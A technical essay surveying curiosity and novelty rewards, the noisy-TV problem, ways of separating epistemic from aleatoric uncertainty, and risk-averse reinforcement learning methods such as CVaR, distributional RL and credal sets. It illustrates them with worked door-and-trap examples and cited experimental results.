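*Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* (Yanagisawa and Honda, 2025) derives the Wundt curve from information gain, which is how much an observation changes an agent's beliefs. If the agent's expectations and measurement errors both follow bell curves, information gain grows with the square of the prediction error, so the agent should find the most surprising observation the most rewarding.

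They get an inverted U by adding a small constant ε to the probability of every observation, to represent the random activity of neurons. The agent must then consider that an observation may be meaningless. The weight it gives to the observation is

e(δ) / (e(δ) + ε), where e(δ) = exp(−δ² / 2(σₚ² + σₗ²)).

δ is the prediction error, σₚ² is the variance of the agent's expectation and σₗ² is the variance of the measurement. In their example, these variances are 10 and 1, and ε is 0.001. The agent gives an observation 99.7 per cent weight when the error is 5, half weight when it is 12.3, and 3.5 per cent when it is 15. Beyond that point, it treats the observation as noise and hardly changes its beliefs, so information gain falls back towards zero.

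In this theoretical model, the agent loses interest on the falling side of the curve because it cannot make sense of the observation, whether or not the observation signals danger. The peak also moves to larger errors as the agent's expectations become less certain. An inexperienced agent would therefore be drawn to bigger surprises than an experienced one, which is the opposite of what caution would call for.

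*A rational analysis of curiosity* (2017) derives another inverted U, between curiosity and confidence, from the assumption that an agent should learn what it is likely to need. The curve appears when the things an agent has encountered often are also the things it is likely to need again. If the two are unrelated, curiosity is highest for whatever the agent has encountered least. The curve therefore depends on what is useful in the environment, not on what is dangerous there.

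Real animals sometimes avoid unfamiliar things rather than merely losing interest in them. *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning* calls this avoidance, known as neophobia, an "apparently inconsistent observation", since animals also prefer novelty. The two seem inconsistent only if one expects curiosity to explain both. A loudspeaker beside a feeding dish delayed woodpecker finches' meal, even though it isn't hard to learn about.

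### Problems of middling difficulty

The same preference for the middle now helps train language models. In self-play, a model learns from problems that it or another model made up, so people don't have to write them. It learns little from problems it always solves or never solves. *Absolute Zero* (2025) has a single model propose and solve problems, and rewards each proposal for how much the model could learn from it. As *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains, the first such system used coding tasks, for which the training environment can check each proposal and provide a correct answer.

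R-Zero uses two models, a challenger that poses problems and a solver. Its reward for the challenger has an explicit peak:

reward = 1 − 2|p − 1/2|

Here p is the share of the solver's attempts that give its most common answer. The challenger's reward is 1 if five of ten attempts agree, 0.2 if nine agree, and 0 if all ten agree. Because p measures agreement and not correctness, a problem looks easy if the solver always makes the same mistake on it.

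*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which builds on R-Zero to train models that use tools, objects that this reward captures "only how confused the solver is". The solver's answers to a problem can split evenly even when the problem teaches it nothing about using tools. The same objection applies to harm, since the formula does not depend on what a problem is about. Among newer systems, *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge along with the challenger and solver, and *G-Zero* (2026) extends self-play to open-ended answers.

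### Two equally novel objects

Suppose an agent comes across a wind-up toy and an unexploded shell. It has never seen anything quite like either, and both have a novelty of 0.5. The hedonic function gives the same reward, 0.76, for approaching either one.

Changing the slope, the thresholds or the weight of the aversion doesn't help, because the function receives only n and so gives the same output for any two objects with the same novelty. Raising the aversion until objects with a novelty of 0.5 become unattractive would make the agent avoid the toy as well. Learning progress has the same problem if the agent expects to learn equally quickly from both objects.

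Other common curiosity rewards do not measure harm either. *Merits of curiosity*, by Gruaz, Modirshanechi and Brea, compares six intrinsic rewards, including novelty, surprise and information gain, in simulated mazes. It evaluates the agents by how much of the maze they found, how accurately they learned its layout and how evenly they visited its parts. A combination of novelty and information gain came close to the best result on all three measures, but none of these measures includes injury. The paper also cites an experiment in which people accepted the risk of an electric shock to learn the secret of a magic trick. They knew the danger, so curiosity can sometimes outweigh even a known threat.

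The door example shows how the curve interacts with an agent's beliefs about danger. Without a novelty reward, the agent enters if the probability of a trap, q, is below 0.5. Suppose the designer adds a reward of 10 × H(n) for entering, where n is the door's novelty.

| Novelty of the door | Aversion weight w | Reward for entering | Agent enters if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 7.6 | 0.88 |
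| 0.9 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | −3.2 | 0.34 |

With equal weights, the agent is bolder than it would be without the curve, even at a very strange door. At a moderately novel door it is much bolder, and enters even when the chance of a trap is 85 per cent. It is more cautious only with the heavier aversion, but then it also turns down a strange door with q = 0.4, even though that door is worth 12 and the safe path is worth 10. If q already reflects everything the agent knows, including how strange the door looks, this extra caution only loses reward.

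### Novelty as a sign of danger

The best reply to this test is that the curve could still protect an agent if strange things are more dangerous on average, even if it doesn't separate every harmless object from every deadly one. *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity* similarly notes that a stimulus may signal danger, so a certain degree of threat may suppress curiosity.

Familiarity is a real but limited sign of safety. Like the surviving agent in Martin and colleagues' proof, an agent that has often handled an object and is still alive has evidence that the object is safe, but it has no such evidence about a new one.

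Rewarding only moderate novelty can greatly improve an agent's chance of survival. Suppose 1 per cent of moderately novel objects are deadly, compared with 20 per cent of very novel ones. An agent would have a 90 per cent chance of surviving ten moderately novel objects, but only an 11 per cent chance of surviving ten very novel ones. However, an agent that is still rewarded for moderate novelty will go on to investigate more objects, and its chance of surviving 100 moderately novel ones is only 37 per cent.

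A preference for moderate novelty also makes an agent explore in small steps from what it knows. If harm grows gradually with distance from the familiar, as Liaw and Plaut assume, the agent can learn from mild forms of a hazard before it meets severe ones. But Merrick describes the most interesting tasks as "similar-yet-different" to earlier ones, and a poisonous mushroom that looks much like an edible one fits that description. The curve also gives no protection from familiar hazards. A cliff that the agent passes every day has a novelty close to 0, so any fear of falling must have another source.

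The agent can't safely learn how strongly novelty and danger are correlated, because it would have to investigate very strange things. A designer or evolution therefore has to set the thresholds and the weight of the aversion in advance. The curve then acts as a crude hazard prior that depends only on how strange something is. An agent that also responded to sharp teeth or sudden movement could treat two equally strange objects differently, but its reward would no longer depend on novelty alone.

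## Which uncertainty should attract an agent, and which should repel it?

Suppose an agent is rewarded for errors in predicting what it will see next, and it finds a television showing static. If each pixel is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error stays at 0.25 per pixel however long the agent watches. Everywhere else the reward fades as the agent learns, so the agent eventually stays at the television. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

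The agent predicts a new room badly because it lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty), and it predicts static badly because static is random (aleatoric uncertainty). Several methods separate the two fairly well and reward only epistemic uncertainty, but that leaves open whether an agent should approach what it doesn't know.

### Four reasons for a wrong prediction

In the RND paper, Burda and colleagues list four sources of prediction error:

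- The predictor has seen too few similar examples.
- The outcome is random.
- The predictor lacks necessary information, or is too simple for the task.
- Training fails to find the best predictor that the network could represent.

Prediction error is useful as an exploration bonus only when it comes from having seen too little similar data. It can also come from randomness in the target, or from a model that lacks the information or capacity to predict the target. Random network distillation (RND) avoids these other two sources because its target is a fixed, deterministic network that the predictor network can represent.

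A curious agent can get stuck on a task that is too hard, just as it can on one that is random. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) gives the example of a robot arm playing with a bunch of keys. The keys obey ordinary physics, but predicting where each one will land is so difficult that the arm might never move on to other objects.

Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, calculated how strongly noise attracts an agent that maximises the entropy (unpredictability) of its observations. If the agent can divide its time freely, it spends time in each state in proportion to eʰ, where h is the entropy of its observations there. Suppose a house has nine rooms that never change and a tenth with a television showing one of 1,000 equally likely pictures. Then eʰ is 1 for each unchanging room and 1,000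 for the tenth, so the agent spends 99 per cent of its time with the television.

### Splitting the error

To see what a better reward would measure, suppose we train several copies of a model on different samples of the same experience. Their average squared error has three parts:

error = noise + bias² + variance

In the table, four copies predict a single number. Noise is the variance of the outcome, bias is the gap between the copies' average prediction and the average outcome, and variance is how much the copies disagree.

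| Situation | Outcome | Predictions | Noise | Bias² | Variance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New room | Always 6 | 2, 4, 8, 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| New television | 0 or 10 | 1, 3, 7, 9 | 25 | 0 | 10 | 35 |
| Familiar television | 0 or 10 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Puzzle too hard for the model | Always 6 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |

An agent rewarded with the total error prefers the familiar television to the new room, by 25 to 10, but an agent rewarded with only the variance prefers the new room, by 10 to 0. The new television also earns 10, which is reasonable because the agent can't yet know that the pictures are random.

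Pathak and colleagues use this variance as the reward. They train five models with different starting weights, each on its own random sample of the agent's experience. In one test, a handwritten 0 always led to another 0, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. With enough examples, the models' disagreement fell almost to zero for both digits, but the prediction error stayed high after a 1. In a simulated maze, the method did about as well as a prediction-error reward when there was no television, and better when the maze had a television whose channel the agent could change.

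Models can also agree because they make the same mistake, as they do about the puzzle. A curious agent loses little by ignoring a puzzle, but an agent that relied on disagreement to detect danger would get no warning when the models shared a mistake.

### Subtracting the noise

Training five models is expensive. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, use one network with two outputs, a prediction of the next observation and an estimate of the noise in it. The reward, averaged over the parts of the observation, is

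reward = squared error − η × estimated noise,

where η sets how much of the noise to subtract. During training, the network pays a smaller penalty for an error if it estimated a lot of noise, but it also pays a charge that grows with the estimate. This stops it from treating everything as noise.

With η = 1 and perfect noise estimates, the new room and the new television in the table would each earn 10, the familiar television 0 and the puzzle 25. But the network learns to estimate noise from the size of its own errors, so it would probably come to treat the puzzle as noise too.

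Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested the method in a small grid world with several rooms. One action, the "television", only filled about half of the agent's view with random values. An agent rewarded for plain prediction error visited far fewer places when this action was available, but the noise-subtracting agent was almost unaffected.

They also gave Super Mario and Space Invaders an extra action that showed random photographs. The noise-subtracting agent beat RND in these modified games, although RND did better in the originals. RND still has a high error on every photograph the agent hasn't seen before, so a large enough supply of new ones can keep the agent choosing that action for a long time.

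The game Bank Heist has its own version of the noisy-television problem. The player drives a getaway car through mazes, and the banks move to random places each time the car leaves a maze and returns. A curious agent learned to leave and re-enter repeatedly while dropping dynamite, whose explosions it couldn't predict. Banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, so the agent scored well while seeing little of the maze. With the noise subtracted, it covered more of the maze but scored less.

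The noise estimate is least reliable in situations unlike the training data, where exploration depends on it most. If the network wrongly treats something new as noise, the agent stops exploring it too early.

### Paying for information

Nikolov, Kirschner and colleagues (2018), in *Information-Directed Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, leave the reward alone and use both uncertainties to choose actions. Their agent picks the action with the lowest value of

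(possible loss)² / ln(1 + σ²/ρ²).

The possible loss is the gap between the highest plausible value of any action and the lowest plausible value of this one. σ² measures the disagreement among ten value estimates, and ρ² is the variance of the action's returns relative to the average variance over all actions. The denominator is therefore an estimate of how much the agent would learn.

Suppose two actions each have a possible loss of 2 and σ² = 1, but the noise variance ρ² is 0.5 for one and 1.5 for the other. The quieter action has a ratio of 4/1.10 = 3.6 and the noisier one 4/0.51 = 7.8, so the agent tries the quieter one. A standard confidence bound ignores ρ² and would treat the two actions alike. Noise makes an action less attractive here only because it slows learning. The agent would still choose the quieter action if that action's possible loss were 2.5, since its ratio would then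 be 5.7.

On 55 Atari games, an agent that treated the noise as constant had a median score of 187 per cent of human performance and a mean of 757 per cent. With a learned noise estimate, the median rose to 253 per cent and the mean to 1,058 per cent. An earlier agent that used the same network as the constant-noise version but explored differently reached 139 and 553 per cent. Modelling both uncertainties may not be essential, though, because IQN, a rival method, had a mean of 1,048 per cent without estimating epistemic uncertainty.

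### Unpredictability as a threat

These methods treat noise as a waste of time. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, treat it as something to fight. They start from the idea that living things survive by keeping their surroundings orderly, and reward the agent for avoiding surprise:

reward = ln p(s)

Here p(s) is the probability of the new state under a model of the states the agent has visited so far in the episode. The agent receives a reward of −0.7 for a state with a probability of one half, and −6.9 for one with a probability of 1 in 1,000.

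Avoiding surprise works well in environments that become disordered on their own. In Tetris, blocks pile up unless the player clears them, and a surprise-avoiding agent learned to play almost perfectly without seeing the game's reward. Novelty-seeking agents built increasingly varied piles, and their scores got worse. In the shooting game Doom, the surprise-avoiding agent learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid that started out sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge, whereas novelty-seeking humanoids jumped off.

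An agent can learn to be careful without a danger signal, but these tasks suit the method because the harmful states are also the unusual ones. A trap that looks the same on every step is perfectly predictable, so an agent stuck in one would soon earn close to the maximum reward.

In a quiet environment, an agent can avoid surprise by doing nothing. Fickinger and colleagues describe this "dark room problem" as the opposite of the noisy-TV problem. An agent that tries only to avoid surprise may also explore too little in a hostile environment. Berseth and colleagues built a haunted house in which enemies chase the agent and the doors to a safe room move between episodes. The agent didn't reach the safe room until the researchers added a count bonus. It then learned to search for the doors, accepting more surprise early on in return for much less later.

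Some designers therefore combine seeking surprise with avoiding it. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a bandit algorithm to choose between the two. The algorithm favours whichever choice moves the agent's surprise further from the level that random behaviour would produce, so the agent avoids surprise in chaotic environments and seeks it in quiet ones.

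Fickinger and colleagues instead have two policies take turns controlling the same agent. The Explore policy is trained to put the agent in surprising situations, and the Control policy is trained to return it to predictable ones. The Explore policy gets the most reward when the Control policy fails, which would be a dangerous incentive in an environment where some disorder is permanent. Neither system accounts for whether a surprise could do lasting harm.

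### The same doubt, opposite advice

Researchers who separate the two uncertainties still disagree about how an agent should respond to them. In *InDRiVE* (2025), disagreement within an ensemble attracts a driving agent to situations that its model predicts poorly. Offline methods, such as the one by Jin and colleagues, subtract a penalty for lack of data, which keeps the agent away from such situations.

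*Stochastic Actor-Critic* (Özalp, 2026) argues that when an agent can still explore, it should visit unfamiliar states and actions rather than be penalized for doing so, and that only aleatoric uncertainty should make it pessimistic. Its method lowers each learning target in proportion to the estimated randomness of the next step. This is mainly meant to stop the agent from overestimating values, but it also makes the agent avoid risk.

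In the door example, suppose an agent has ten equally credible models, of which seven predict a trap, worth 0, and three predict a return of 20. Their predictions average 6, with a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 × 20² = 84. If the agent can look through a keyhole without losing any return, it should, because this raises its expected return from 10, the return from staying on the path, to 13. If it can only find out by entering, it should stay on the path. The variance is 84 in both cases, and no measure of uncertainty shows whether the agent can survive finding out.

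An agent can calculate Pathak and colleagues' disagreement measure before it acts, but it can calculate its prediction error only afterwards, when it may be too late to avoid harm. A designer could therefore use disagreement as a warning as well as a reward.

An agent can sensibly ignore aleatoric uncertainty when it is harmless, as with the randomness of static. But a driver has good reason to avoid a 10 per cent chance of brake failure, even though watching cannot reduce that uncertainty either.

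### A road with too few recorded crashes

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an agent guards against a known risk but not against its own ignorance. A simulated car has to reach a goal on an 11 × 13 grid. Each step subtracts 1 from the return, reaching the goal adds 40, and a crash subtracts 8 and ends the drive. The short route takes 8 steps and crosses three hazard cells, each with a 10 per cent chance of a crash, so the overall chance of crashing is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. Its average return is 20.4. A safe detour takes 26 steps and always returns 14.

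The agents plan from fixed data. These contain 1,000 observations of every ordinary cell but only k observations of each hazard cell, where k ranges from 1 to 50. Löhr and colleagues compared three agents:

- One estimates each cell's crash probability from the observed frequency and maximises the average return.
- Another uses the same estimates but judges each plan by its worst tenth of outcomes, a form of CVaR.
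- The last also looks at the worst tenth, but replaces each estimate with a credal set, which is a set of plausible probability distributions. It plans for the least favourable members of these sets.

A crash probability belongs to the set if it makes the observed record at least 15 per cent as likely as the best-fitting probability does. After k observations without a crash, the highest plausible probability is

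1 − 0.15^(1/k),

which is 85 per cent for one observation, 21 per cent for eight and 9 per cent for twenty.

The researchers repeated the test on a much larger map, where the short route crosses twelve hazard cells and has a 13.5 per cent chance of a crash. The table shows how often each agent crashed.

| Agent | Small map | Larger map |
|---|---|---|
| Average return, single estimates | About 27% | About 13% |
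| Worst tenth, single estimates | Unsafe while observations were few | About 13% with up to 67 observations per hazard cell, safe from 167 |
| Worst tenth, credal sets | 0% | 0% |

The second agent was averse to risk but failed because its data showed no risk to avoid. With four observations, a hazard cell has a 66 per cent chance of showing no crashes, in which case its estimated crash probability is exactly 0. A route through such cells appears to have no bad outcomes, so focusing on the worst tenth of outcomes makes no difference. With more observations, crashes appear in the data and the agent takes the detour.

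Löhr and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated hospital triage, where the worst mistake is to send a patient with sepsis home. When the training data contained no cases of an unusual form of sepsis, a standard risk-averse method failed in the same way as an ordinary model. With credal sets, the average loss over the worst tenth of decisions stayed between 6.4 and 6.9, whether the data contained none of these cases or 120.

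The car never crashes, but its average return is 14 instead of 20.4, a loss of 6.4. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how one judges a gamble like the door. If only the average matters, the agent that kept crashing was right to take the short route. The credal agent would also take the detour around a harmless road, because such a road would produce the same data, one clean observation of each cell. Because the agent plans from fixed data, the experiment doesn't show whether it could safely learn more.

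The detour looks safe only because the data cover it well. Even after 1,000 clean observations, the crash probability in each ordinary cell could plausibly be as high as 0.19 per cent, which adds up to 4.6 per cent over the whole detour. With far fewer observations, the detour might look as dangerous as the short route.

If nobody has opened a door, the data are equally compatible with every probability from 0 to 1 that it hides a trap. An agent whose credal set contains all these probabilities plans for the worst case, a certain trap, and so stays on the path, much like Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent. But credal sets represent doubt only about how likely a crash is. Löhr and colleagues had already specified in the planning problem that a cell could cause a crash and what the penalty would be. If the model had left crashes out, doubt about probabilities would not have kept the car off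 the short route.

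## What does a risk-averse objective do to exploration?

A risk-averse objective did not protect the simulated car when its data contained no crashes, because such an objective only gives more weight to bad outcomes to which the agent already assigns some probability.

The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes:

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α F⁻¹(u) du

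Z is the return, and F⁻¹(u) is its u-quantile, the value that a fraction u of outcomes fall below. With α = 1 the objective is the ordinary average, and with α = 0.05 it counts only the worst 5% of outcomes.

The door in the running example returns 0 with probability q and 20 otherwise. If q is below α, the worst fraction α contains all the traps plus some good outcomes, so the door is worth

20(α − q)/α = 20(1 − q/α).

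If q is α or more, the worst fraction contains only traps and the door is worth 0. The path always returns 10, so the agent takes the door only if q < α/2. With α = 0.1, the chance of a trap must be below 5 per cent.

A risk-neutral agent that believed the probability of a trap was q/α, capped at 1, would make the same choice. This follows from another way to calculate CVaR, which *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) builds on. CVaR is the lowest expected return that an adversary could cause if it could multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α, as long as the probabilities still added up to 1. At the door, the adversary would raise the probability of a trap as far as this limit allows.

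A larger reward has less influence on a risk-averse agent than on a risk-neutral one. If the door gives m per step instead of 2, the risk-averse agent enters when q, the chance of a trap, is below α(1 − 1/m). For a reward of 10 per step, the risk-neutral agent accepted an 85 per cent chance of a trap. With α = 0.1, the risk-averse agent's limit is 9 per cent, and no reward is large enough to make it accept 10 per cent.

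But risk aversion is not always equivalent to a pessimistic belief. Suppose the agent can bet that there is a trap, winning 20 if it is right and nothing otherwise, with q = 0.3 and α = 0.5. An agent that believed the probability of a trap was 0.6 would value the bet at 12. The risk-averse agent values it at 0, because it loses the bet with probability 0.7, so the worst half of outcomes contains no wins. The values differ because the imaginary adversary chooses new probabilities for each option, while a belief stays the same across options.

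If the agent thinks a trap is impossible, q/α is 0 for every α and the agent goes in. Risk aversion only multiplies the probability the agent already assigns to a hazard, so the agent still needs a prior that treats the hazard as possible.

### Learning the whole distribution

Standard methods learn only the expected return of each action. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expected Values*, give the example of one action that always returns 5 and another that returns 10 or 0 with equal probability. Both average 5, but when α is 0.5 or lower, the first has a CVaR of 5 and the second has a CVaR of 0.

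Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the probability distribution of the return. The C51 method fixes 51 possible returns and learns a probability for each. QR-DQN, from *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017), fixes the probabilities and learns the corresponding returns. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2019) explains the loss that makes this possible. For the quantile at level τ, an outcome that exceeds the estimate by u adds τu to the loss, and one that falls below it by u adds (1 − τ)u. At τ = 0.1, an estimate that is too high is penalized nine times as much as one that is too low by the same amount, so the estimate settles where a tenth of the outcomes lie below it.

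With ten evenly spaced quantiles and q = 0.3, the learned returns for the door would be three 0s and seven 20s. All ten average 14, which is the expected return. The lowest five average 8, which is the CVaR at α = 0.5. A risk-averse agent picks the action whose lowest quantiles have the highest average.

*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) removes the fixed levels. Its network, IQN, takes a level τ as an input and outputs the return at that level. Averaging the outputs over random levels between 0 and 1 gives the expected return, and restricting the levels to between 0 and 0.25 gives the CVaR at α = 0.25. *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a similar risk-sensitive score for both exploration and the final decisions.

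These networks learn from returns the agent has experienced, so they mainly capture randomness in the environment. The agent has never opened the door, so the network's output for it depends on the network's starting weights and on what it has learned elsewhere. The lowest quantiles of that output could be high or low for reasons unrelated to traps.

### A plan the agent abandons

In a task with many steps, the designer must also decide when to apply CVaR. Static CVaR applies once, to the total return, which is what people usually mean by the risk of a plan. But an agent that recalculates it partway through the task may abandon a plan it was right to make.

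Suppose a fair coin toss on the way to the door gives the agent 20 for heads and nothing for tails, again with q = 0.3 and α = 0.5. The agent's total is at least 20 after heads and at most 20 after tails, so the worst half of the outcomes is the half with tails. After tails, the agent averages 14 if it enters the door and 10 if it takes the path, so the best plan is to enter. But if the agent applies α = 0.5 to the remaining outcomes after getting tails, it values the door at 8 and the path at 10. It then takes the path, and the value of the whole plan falls from 14 to 10.

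Two approaches avoid this. With precommitted CVaR, the agent keeps to the plan that was best at the start, which requires changing its risk level as it goes. After tails it uses α = 1, because every outcome it can still reach already belongs to the worst half. With nested CVaR, the agent applies CVaR at every step to the reward plus the value of the next state. Its plan before the toss already includes refusing the door, so it values the whole task at 10. It never departs from that plan, but it gives up the 14.

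Nested CVaR can become extremely cautious over many steps. Suppose each of ten coin tosses pays 1 for heads. With α = 0.5, nested CVaR counts only tails at every toss, so the total value is 0, although the chance of ten tails in a row is 1 in 1,024. The static CVaR of the total is about 3.8. According to *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026), nested objectives often lead to overly conservative behaviour and are harder to interpret.

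To follow a precommitted plan, an agent has to remember how much reward it has collected. A third formula for CVaR shows why:

CVaR_α(Z) = max over η of { η − E[max(η − Z, 0)]/α }

For a given target η, the agent only has to minimise its average shortfall, which depends on the running total. In the coin example the best target is 20. The path leaves a shortfall of 10 half the time, so its average shortfall is 5 and its value is 20 − 5/0.5 = 10. The door leaves a shortfall of 20 in 15 per cent of cases, so its average shortfall is 3 and its value is 20 − 3/0.5 = 14.

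Earlier methods based on this formula gave the agent its entire reward at the end of the task. Muni and colleagues instead reward each step by how much it reduces the shortfall, which gives the agent feedback throughout without changing the best policy. This makes exploration easier, for the same reason that bonuses help in games with rare rewards. They also report earlier findings that the usual distributional shortcut, choosing the action with the best low quantiles at each step, gives a policy optimal for neither the static nor the nested objective.

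### Learning only from failures

A common way to train a policy for CVaR is to run a batch of episodes, keep the worst fraction α, and adjust the policy to do better in those. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) showed that learning can stop completely because this method discards the successful episodes, a problem the paper calls "blindness to success".

The main example is a maze in which the agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses 1 point per step, for up to 32 steps. The short path crosses a zone where, one time in five, a guard imposes a penalty that averages 32 points. This path has the best average return, but the longer path around the zone does better in the worst 5 per cent of outcomes.

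With 400 episodes in a batch and α = 0.05, the agent learned only from the worst 20. At some points in training it took the long path in half of its episodes, but none of these was ever among the worst 20. In most batches, the worst 20 were all episodes in which the agent met neither the guard nor the target and scored −32. The method adjusts the policy according to how far each of these 20 returns lies below the best of them, so when they were all equal, it made no adjustment.

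Greenberg and colleagues proved that bigger batches don't help. If a share β of episodes has the same lowest return, and β is larger than α, the probability of escaping within n updates is at most

n · e^(−2N(β − α)²),

where N is the batch size. With α = 0.05, β = 0.25, N = 400 and a million updates, this is about 1 in 80 million.

One remedy is to start with α = 1 and lower it gradually. In the maze, this let the agent learn from its successes, but it settled on the short path, which has the best average. Greenberg and colleagues therefore added a sampler that makes guards more common and their penalties larger during training. The sampler also failed on its own, but with both changes the agent learned the long path. The worst episodes combine bad luck with bad choices, and a cautious agent needs to experience the bad luck without learning only from episodes in which it chose badly.

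In a driving game where the agent follows an erratic car, the combined method reduced the average cost of the worst 1 per cent of episodes by 28 per cent. The standard risk-averse method did worse on those episodes than an agent that ignored risk. But the sampler needs a training environment with adjustable hazards, so whoever sets it up must already know the hazards.

### Exploring boldly to become cautious

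An agent can also use optimism to find a cautious policy. Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, change the learned distribution of returns instead of adding a bonus to the reward. Let F(x) be the share of an action's returns that are at most x. For every x below the highest possible return, their agent replaces F(x) with

max(F(x) − c/√n, 0),

where n is the number of times it has tried the action and c sets the degree of optimism. This moves probability from the lowest returns to the highest possible one.

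Suppose an action has returned 0 in 30 of 100 tries and 10 in the other 70, the highest possible return is 20, and c = 1. The shift is 0.1, so the agent acts as if the probabilities of 0, 10 and 20 were 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. With α = 0.5, this raises the action's CVaR from 4 to 6. After 10,000 tries with the same proportions of returns, the shift would raise it only to 4.2. If the agent had tried the action just once, the shift would be 1 and it would treat a return of 20 as certain. Such an agent would open the untried door however small its α was.

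Keramati and colleagues say their method is for settings where bad outcomes are "undesirable but not catastrophic". In one test, the agent must keep a machine running through 25 states before it can choose between a replacement with a high but predictable cost and an option with a lower but highly variable cost. An agent acting at random would get that far about once in 17 million attempts. The optimistic agent quickly learned to choose the predictable replacement.

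Optimistic exploration can reduce harm during training because the agent finds a safe policy sooner. In a diabetes simulator, one virtual patient had dangerously high or low blood sugar in 4.2 per cent of training episodes when the agent explored optimistically, compared with 11.2 per cent when it explored at random. For two other patients, the share fell from 2.3 to 1.4 per cent and from 3.3 to 1.7 per cent.

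The theory is less complete than for expected returns. Keramati and colleagues proved that their estimates converge and are optimistic when the agent evaluates a fixed policy, but they did not show how quickly the agent finds the best policy. *Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds* (2022) uses the same shift to prove regret bounds for a different risk measure. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives* (2026) notes that online learning is still much less well understood when the objective is a single quantile of the return.

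Trinh and colleagues apply the same combination to tree search, where an agent plans by simulating possible futures. Their agent scores each action by its CVaR plus a bonus that shrinks as the agent tries that action more often in simulation. Bold exploration is harmless here because falling into a simulated trap only uses computing time. But the agent can learn to avoid a trap only if the simulation contains it.

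### Changing the level of risk

Greenberg and colleagues' agent started neutral to risk. *Risk Perspective Exploration in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Kim and Yun, 2022) went further and started with risk-seeking agents, which judge actions by the top quarter of their learned returns. The range then widens to include all returns and, if the agent is to end up risk-averse, narrows to the bottom quarter.

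They tested this on teams of agents fighting battles in the game StarCraft. Teams trained with the schedule had a higher final win rate than teams that were risk-averse from the start in seven of eight scenarios. In one, the rate rose from 0.2 to 61 per cent. Neither kind of team won in the eighth scenario. The schedule lasted at most 50,000 of the 8 million training steps, and longer schedules did worse. Teams that stayed risk-seeking failed in every scenario. *Toward Risk-based Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a similar schedule that goes from risk-seeking to risk-neutral.

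Starting out risk-seeking is safe only if the agent survives the risks it takes. An agent that judges actions by their top quarter of outcomes values the door at 20 for any q up to 0.75. It also places a high value on any action with very variable returns, so it faces a version of the noisy-TV problem. Cho, Han and colleagues (2023) warn in *Pitfall of Optimism* that optimism based on the estimated variance of returns can bias the data an agent collects. Their agent varies its attitude to risk at random while aiming for the highest expected return. They proved that it converges to the best return, and it beat other distributional methods on 55 Atari games.

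*Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues, 2021) sets the risk level at every step from the error of random network distillation, so the agent's caution depends on how familiar its situation is. In simulated walking tasks, this cut failures by a factor of up to seven. The method addresses the main gap in distributional methods, whose learned returns don't record what the agent hasn't tried. But because it adjusts caution by novelty alone, it would treat a harmless situation and a dangerous one alike if they were equally unfamiliar.

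Risk aversion can improve exploration. *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (Markowitz, 2022) reports that moderately pessimistic objectives did so in six simulated safety tasks, because they kept the agent working on situations it handled badly. This is compatible with the maze result, since an agent that gives extra weight to its failures still learns from its successes, whereas one that trains on only the worst 5 per cent of outcomes may never learn from them.

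### Caution about both kinds of uncertainty

Rigter and colleagues apply CVaR to the total return in a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), where the state includes the agent's beliefs about its environment and the agent plans for how those beliefs will change. The return depends both on which environment the agent is in and on chance events within it, so a single CVaR covers both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

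A single limit applies to how much the imaginary adversary can change the odds of environments and of chance events within them. With α = 0.1, it can multiply the probability of any complete history by up to 10. For example, it could make a bad environment five times as likely and then make an unlucky event there twice as likely. Rigter and colleagues' algorithm uses tree search to plan against this adversary.

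In one experiment, the agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet on six games. It doesn't know its chance of winning, but its initial belief about that chance averages 10/11. In the other, a car crosses a town on four types of road and has to learn the typical delay on each. The table shows the average return over all episodes, over the worst 3 per cent and over the worst 20 per cent.

| Agent | Betting: worst 3% | Worst 20% | All | Driving: worst 3% | Worst 20% | All |
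|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 0.0 | 17.1 | 59.4 | 5.6 | 21.5 | 50.2 |
| α = 0.2 | 0.0 | 20.1 | 46.8 | 18.9 | 27.8 | 38.3 |
| α = 0.03 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 23.5 | 25.4 | 29.6 |

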